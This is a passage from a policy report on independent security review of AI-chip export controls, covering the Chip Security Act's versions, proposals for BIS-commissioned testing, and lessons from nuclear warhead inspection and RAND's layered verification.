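The calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the teams in the test, which is doubtful for several reasons. Contestants stop at the deadline or when they have to return to their jobs, while a smuggler with a large stock of chips can keep trying for years. Attackers learn from their failures, so the twentieth attempt may be much better than the first. They also choose the weakest point in the system, which may be a server or an employee that the test left out. Skill also varies enormously, as the researcher who found six of FETT's flaws showed. A state could hire that person, and the average result across 580 participants would be a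 poor guide to how well they would do.

The size of the prize also affects how much an unclaimed bounty proves. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi launched a second challenge, offering $20,000 for a practical attack on the encryption that protects the RP2350's firmware. Almost six months later nobody had won, so the company switched off some of the defences to help attackers and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. One reader's comment that the bounty was far too low for people with the necessary skills may be unfair, since the same sum had attracted four successful entries the year before. But a smuggler might gain millions from defeating a control on AI chips, so an unclaimed $20,000 prize would be weak evidence that the control could not be defeated.

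### What a useful report contains

A reader can judge a clean result only if the report gives enough detail about the work behind it. For a location check, the difference might look like this:

| Item | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We reviewed the location feature." | The team tested the chip's firmware and the server protocol against an owner with $500,000 and no fear of leaving traces. It did not examine how the factory handles keys. |
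| Version | "Current firmware" | The chip revision, the firmware's version number and hash, and the date of the server software |
| Access | "Full cooperation from the maker" | Firmware source code, 25 chips and three interviews with designers, but no circuit design files |
| Effort | "Extensive testing" | Five people for six months, including nine person-weeks on physical attacks, with a list of the main equipment |
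| Failed attempts | "No critical issues found" | The team tried 14 lines of attack. Defences stopped nine, and the team abandoned five for lack of time. |
| Expiry | None | The findings lapse after 12 months, at the next firmware release, or when somebody publishes a relevant attack, whichever comes first |

The report should also disclose who paid for the review and who could have blocked its publication.

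Reports probably leave out failed attempts more often than anything else, though these are most of the evidence for a clean result. An attack that the chip's defences stopped is evidence in the control's favour, while one that the team abandoned after a promising start is slight evidence against it and useful for the next team to know about. Raspberry Pi set a good example in its second challenge by publishing a partial result of its own. Its analysts could distinguish an encryption key of all zeros from one of all ones, but couldn't turn this into a method that significantly narrowed down an unknown key. Publishing this was much more informative than reporting only that no attack had succeeded, which would also have been true.

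The methods can stay confidential if publishing them would help smugglers, as long as the public version states how many attempts failed, what kind they were, and why each one ended. S.A.F.E.'s short reports would be more useful to BIS if they had to include these details and the effort spent, and if the maker did not control their release.

The RP2350 also shows why a report needs an expiry date. Ledger's team broke the revised chip about 14 months after its release, so if reviewers found no way to reach the secret in the summer of 2025, their report could have been accurate when they signed it and badly misleading by the autumn of 2026. The chip may still be secure when a report expires, but anyone who wants to keep relying on it should have to get it reviewed again. The new reviewers should start with the attacks that the previous team ran out of time to finish.

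## How could independent review be written into export rules and international agreements?

No American law yet requires anyone to commission an independent review before exporting an AI chip, or to act on a bad result. Yet export controls already depend on things a review would have to establish. Ansari points out that they rest on the assumption that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls provide neither ability. The Chip Security Act is Congress's main attempt to provide those abilities.

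### What the Chip Security Act would require

The version of the *Chip Security Act* that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. By the same deadline, licence holders would have to start reporting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had gone to the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Commerce would also have a year to assess further mechanisms, including ones that check what a chip is computing.

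The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised draft from that July, extended the main deadlines to a year and let Commerce accept on-site audits instead of a technical check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version 42–0 (Office of Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). Huizenga credited the administration's technical assistance and "industry feedback" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June 2026 he proposed adding a further version to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

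The details below about the March version come from the passages Rehman quotes and from FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a summary that supporters wrote the day before the vote. Neither mentions outside testing or protection for researchers, though a summary could omit such a clause.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
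| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A way to reliably verify whether a chip has been diverted, within a year | The same, so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Assessment | Commerce assesses extra mechanisms within a year | Commerce assesses improvements within two years | Commerce recommends mechanisms within 210 days, then assesses improvements within two years |
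| Consultation | None required | The public, other departments and "stakeholders" | The same, and it names hardware-security experts and academics |
| Cybersecurity | Commerce studies whether extra mechanisms would add vulnerabilities, and gives priority to confidentiality | Mechanisms must not affect how the chip works | Commerce studies added vulnerabilities and gives priority to reducing cybersecurity risk. Nothing directs it to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity |
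| Tampering reports | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory, under a rule due within a year | Commerce "may" require them |
| Outside testing | None | None mentioned | None |
| Protection for researchers | None | None mentioned | None |

Consulting outside experts is a weak substitute for letting them test the controls. Under the June amendment, a professor could tell Commerce that a location check seems badly designed, but nobody would have to give the professor the firmware or a chip to test.

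The June amendment would require Commerce to estimate the cost of tampering with chips on a large scale or otherwise getting around the methods it studies, which is close to what a red team produces. But that estimate is part of the later assessment, due within two years, while the first mechanisms become compulsory after one. The 210-day report must cover the cost of installing a mechanism but need not cover the cost of defeating it. BIS could therefore rely on a location check for a year before anyone had to estimate the cost of fooling it.

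Commerce could also make the estimate from published papers alone, but the result could be far too high. The TEE.fail attack cost a tiny fraction of what earlier work had suggested.

The amendment would require Commerce to send Congress a "detailed quantitative analysis" of its reasons before waiving the requirements. The department would not have to send comparable evidence that a mechanism resists attack before making it compulsory.

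Letting Commerce choose audits addresses one industry complaint, that some data centres have no internet connection and so can't reply to a timed challenge. But audits can also be badly designed. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the committee version calls for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors also make random or short-notice visits. A smuggler who knows the inspection date can borrow chips to show the inspector. Whichever option Commerce picks, an outside reviewer should test the inspection procedure as well as the chip.

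The lack of protection for researchers is mainly a risk for work on exported chips. The tampering clause requires exporters to report tampering but doesn't ban it, and nothing in the June amendment directs Commerce to apply its rules to chips inside the United States. A team in Michigan could therefore attack a location check without triggering the reporting duty. But if a Belgian university buys an exported GPU and a doctoral student gets it to report a false location, the exporter might have to tell BIS about attempted tampering, and the clause doesn't distinguish the student from a smuggler. To avoid this, exporters may stop selling to hardware-security groups. A one-sentence exemption for good-faith tests that researchers report to BIS would probably prevent that.

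Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Their article doesn't mention outside testing, but a short news report on a bill of more than 4,000 pages could easily leave that out.

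There is little sign of money for testing either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee version, BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million up to 2031. Those staff would not do laboratory work but would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress.

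### Three proposals for outside scrutiny

In 2024, CNAS proposed red-teaming and bug-bounty programmes overseen by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. The government would presumably pay for the programmes and decide who took part. CNAS linked them to its proposal for regional export licences, which officials would widen as a mechanism was shown to work.

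The link gives a chip maker a reason to want a thorough review, because passing one opens new markets. O'Gara and colleagues see a similar benefit for buyers, because they think hardware mechanisms could at least make Washington less likely to extend export controls to more countries. Users in countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies could then keep using AI chips. The June amendment would allow this approach, since Commerce could vary requirements by region and buyer and recommend looser controls for chips that carry a mechanism.

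If a control fails under CNAS's scheme, the licence stays as narrow as it was. That works well for a new product, but badly when somebody finds the flaw after BIS has widened the licence and 100,000 chips have left the country.

Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, looked for methods that BIS could have running in about a year. Because BIS has few staff, they think the most practical methods rely on help from private companies, including auditors that BIS accredits. These auditors would check chips and their owners, so a bad result would lead to an investigation of the owner. Testing the control itself would require a separate list of accredited laboratories, and any flaw they found would apply to every chip of that design.

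Accreditation gives BIS some power over reviewers, since it can remove a careless one from the list, but it doesn't settle who pays them. If the exporter hires the auditor, as companies usually do with certification, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed an open research programme costing about $30 million. Google's review of Intel's TDX took five people nine months. At CBO's rate of $240,000 per person per year, a review of that size would cost $900,000 in pay, so $30 million would cover about 33 of them. The real number would be much lower, because the programme would also have to pay for chips and laboratory equipment.

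Open research would be the most useful of these proposals to people outside the United States, who could read the results and repeat the experiments. It also suits controls that nobody has built yet, since a failed experiment delays the designers but doesn't affect any chips already abroad. But BIS may not be able to tell from published attacks whether to approve a particular chip for export to Malaysia, so it would still need to commission a test of the finished product.

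### What a rule might look like

A BIS rule could combine parts of these proposals:

1. The maker states which adversary its control should stop and where it wants to sell the chip.
2. It pays a fee to BIS, and BIS picks a laboratory that has not worked for the maker in the past three years.
3. The maker supplies the control's source code, design documents and sample chips.
4. The laboratory reports to BIS and the maker on the same day, and BIS publishes a summary.
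5. BIS grants a licence for the places where the control is good enough, with a date on which it lapses.

The second step is meant to make the chip maker pay for the review without letting it choose the reviewer. The fee could be small. If American firms exported 500,000 AI chips a year, a charge of $10 per chip would raise $5 million, or about 0.03% of the price of each chip if chips sold for $30,000.

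BIS should decide what a bad review result means before it receives one. Once a company's sales depend on that decision, everyone involved will have a reason to argue that any flaw the review found is minor.

| What the laboratory finds | What BIS could do |
|---|---|
| A flaw that a firmware update fixes | Set a deadline, then treat chips without the update as having failed the check |
| An attack that takes expensive work on every chip | Keep licensing sales to low-risk countries and add inspections elsewhere |
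| An attack that is cheap to repeat and that no update can fix | Stop counting the control in licensing decisions, and inspect the riskiest chips already abroad at short notice |
| Nothing, because the maker withheld what the laboratory needed | Treat the control as unreviewed |

The last row matters because without it, a maker could get a clean result by not cooperating. The third row would be painful for BIS too, because it would have to admit that chips it had approved were no longer under control. The agency may therefore prefer not to look very hard. Sending the laboratory's findings to Congress with the annual assessments would make problems harder for BIS to overlook.

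BIS might not need a new law to require independent review. It already attaches conditions to individual export licences, and a review could be one of them. The June amendment would also let Commerce demand "essential information" about chip security mechanisms, but only to record where chips are. Nvidia's lawyers would probably argue that this doesn't cover source code, so Congress would do better to write the right of access into the act.

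### Inspection equipment that neither side trusts

About 30 countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and India but not China, already share some of this work by accepting certain Common Criteria certificates from one another. The arrangement is mostly limited to products that resist attackers with Basic attack potential. That is well short of what an export control needs, but it gives a Malaysian laboratory a recognised starting point.

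An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would be much harder, because each would suspect the other's hardware. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. To check that an object contains plutonium, an inspector has to put a radiation detector next to it. The owner worries that the detector will record secrets about the weapon's design, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to indicate plutonium even if there is none.

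The UK–Norway Initiative began working on this in 2007, using the dismantling of nuclear warheads as its case. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it get any, so British officials couldn't let Norwegians look inside a warhead. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles, which gave each some experience of the other's concerns. The Norwegians played Torland, an imaginary nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The mock-up bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and no real secrets were at risk.

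The two countries also designed a detector together. Gamma rays from a warhead can reveal its design, so the detector has an "information barrier", which hides the measurements from the inspector and shows only a green or a red light. Green means the object meets a criterion both sides agreed on beforehand.

Both sides then have to trust the same box. The procedure that arms-control specialists favour goes roughly like this:

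1. Both sides agree on the design and can read all of it, including the software.
2. They have a batch of identical devices made.
3. The host examines the devices, to make sure that they are safe near a weapon and transmit nothing.
4. The inspectors pick one at random to use and several others to take home and dismantle.
5. The host keeps the one that went near the weapon, because it may now hold secrets.

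Most of the inspectors' protection comes from choosing devices at random. Suppose they pick one of ten devices to use and three others to take home. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will find out, assuming they can recognise a rigged device. If it rigs one, there is a 90% chance that they use a different one. The host does best by rigging two. Even then, it has only a 13% chance of getting a rigged device into use without the inspectors taking the other one home, and there is a 53% chance that they take at least one rigged device home.

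It also helps if the device is very simple. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around a 1970s processor, the kind used in the Apple II home computer. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, so people can study them individually, and its makers could hardly have planned to interfere with a warhead inspection decades later.

Seals and cameras can show that the object leaving the workshop is the one that went in, and the detector can show that it contains the right material. These checks don't prove that the object was a warhead to begin with. A host could present a convincing fake and keep the real weapon elsewhere.

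### What carries over to AI chips

Rival states could more realistically design a small separate device that monitors a GPU than the GPU itself. They won't design a GPU together because the chips are far too complex, Nvidia guards their design, and their firmware keeps changing. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is one candidate for the separate device, since it could work like an information barrier, revealing only the answer to the question both sides had agreed on.

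A separate monitoring device would also be cheaper to sample. Destroying a random sample of 300 GPUs would cost $9 million, whereas destroying 300 monitoring devices at, say, $300 each would cost $90,000. Inspectors could take home only devices that had never been connected to a chip, since a connected device might contain somebody's model weights.

The main difference is that a radiation detector is needed only for an afternoon, with both sides in the room, while a monitoring device would sit in the host's data centre for years, where the host would have repeated chances to tamper with it. Random selection shows that the devices were sound on delivery, but gives little evidence of their condition a year later. Inspectors would have to return at short notice, remove some devices at random and replace them. The enclosure would also have to withstand the kind of tests that defeated every seal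 Johnston's team tried.

Undeclared chips pose a problem similar to that of fake warheads. Even a perfect device on every declared GPU would give no information about a hidden data centre. The current wording of the Chip Security Act allows Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the Act to require this, partly because the records could help to verify a later treaty. The records would reduce the number of American chips that could go missing, but they wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself.

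*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, deals with such gaps by not depending on any one method. It describes six layers of verification:

- one uses security features built into the AI chips;
- two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips;
- three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

RAND considers the six layers largely independent. Independence makes it less likely that all of them would miss the same violation. If each layer had a 40% chance of missing a serious violation, and the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it about 0.4% of the time (0.4^6). If a single flaw, perhaps in a component that the chip and both monitoring devices share, disabled all three hardware layers, the other three would miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4^3). That is about 16 times as often, but the violator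 would still face a 94% chance of discovery.

A failed review of a chip-level control need not end an agreement, provided the parties were not relying on the control alone. The calculation also shows why reviewers should check whether the layers share a supplier, a processor or a signing key. A flaw in a shared part does far more damage than its own layer's failure rate would suggest. The 40% is invented, though, and nobody has real figures. RAND itself notes that some of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested. Its human layers would probably work less well in a country where whistleblowers go to prison.

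### Objections

#### Cost and delay

Smugglers face no new obstacle while the controls are under review. FDD Action cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Research costing $30 million is cheap by comparison, even if it prevents only a small share of the smuggling, so the delay is a stronger objection than the cost.

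Delay is a more serious worry, particularly as companies that dislike the controls have previously asked for more study. The trade bodies that called for a technical review before any legislation wanted NIST to lead the review. NIST is a reasonable choice, but making Congress wait for the result could delay a law indefinitely. A review that took nine months, as Google's did, would finish too late for the June amendment's 210-day report but could still finish before the mechanisms became compulsory.

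Some controls could also go into use while reviewers are still testing them. The Office of Senator Cotton concedes in a letter about the act that "no tool is foolproof", which is a fair defence of a location check. Even a weak check catches careless smugglers, and it does little harm as long as BIS hasn't relaxed other controls in exchange for it. But reviewers should finish testing an operating licence before it goes into use, even if that takes two years, because a flaw might let a stranger switch off a hospital's computers. Chip designers need a long lead time anyway, which is why O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on these mechanisms can't wait until policymakers want them.

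#### Capture

A reviewer can end up serving the people it is supposed to check. With industry, the obvious risk is that a laboratory hoping for other work from Nvidia will review its chips leniently. Having BIS assign the laboratory would reduce this risk, as would publishing the results and occasionally paying a second team to repeat a review without telling the first.

Intelligence agencies have expertise that reviewers want, but an agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret. Putting a civilian agency such as CISA in charge of the review is sensible but may not be enough. With the Clipper chip, NIST was officially in charge, but the outside experts still did their work at the NSA.

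The best safeguard is probably at least one reviewer who has no security clearance or contract and works from a chip bought on the open market. That person would see much less than a cleared laboratory, but nobody could order them to keep their findings secret. Blaze was roughly in this position with the Clipper chip. Export rules can't create such reviewers, but they can avoid restricting their work, which is another reason to exempt good-faith research from the tampering clause.

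#### Giving secrets to a rival

A joint review with China would show Chinese engineers how an American control works, and possibly how the chip around it works, which Washington has spent years trying to prevent. The two sides could limit this exposure by sharing only a monitoring device that sits outside the GPU. Its design would have to be public anyway for either side to trust it. They would have to accept that such a device can detect less than one built into the GPU.

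Flaws are more awkward to handle than designs. If American and Chinese reviewers find a weakness together, both governments learn at the same time how to cheat, but each would also know that the other was watching for that method. It would be worse if one side found the weakness alone and said nothing. No agreement can prevent this, which is a strong argument for using several layers of safeguards and replacing devices regularly.

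An agreement can settle in advance how the parties will handle reported flaws. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise technical problems in private. A similar body for AI chips could require each side to report a flaw within a few days and could allow extra inspections until the affected devices had been replaced. Without such a fallback, a government that discovers its monitoring has failed must either denounce the agreement or keep quiet about the failure.
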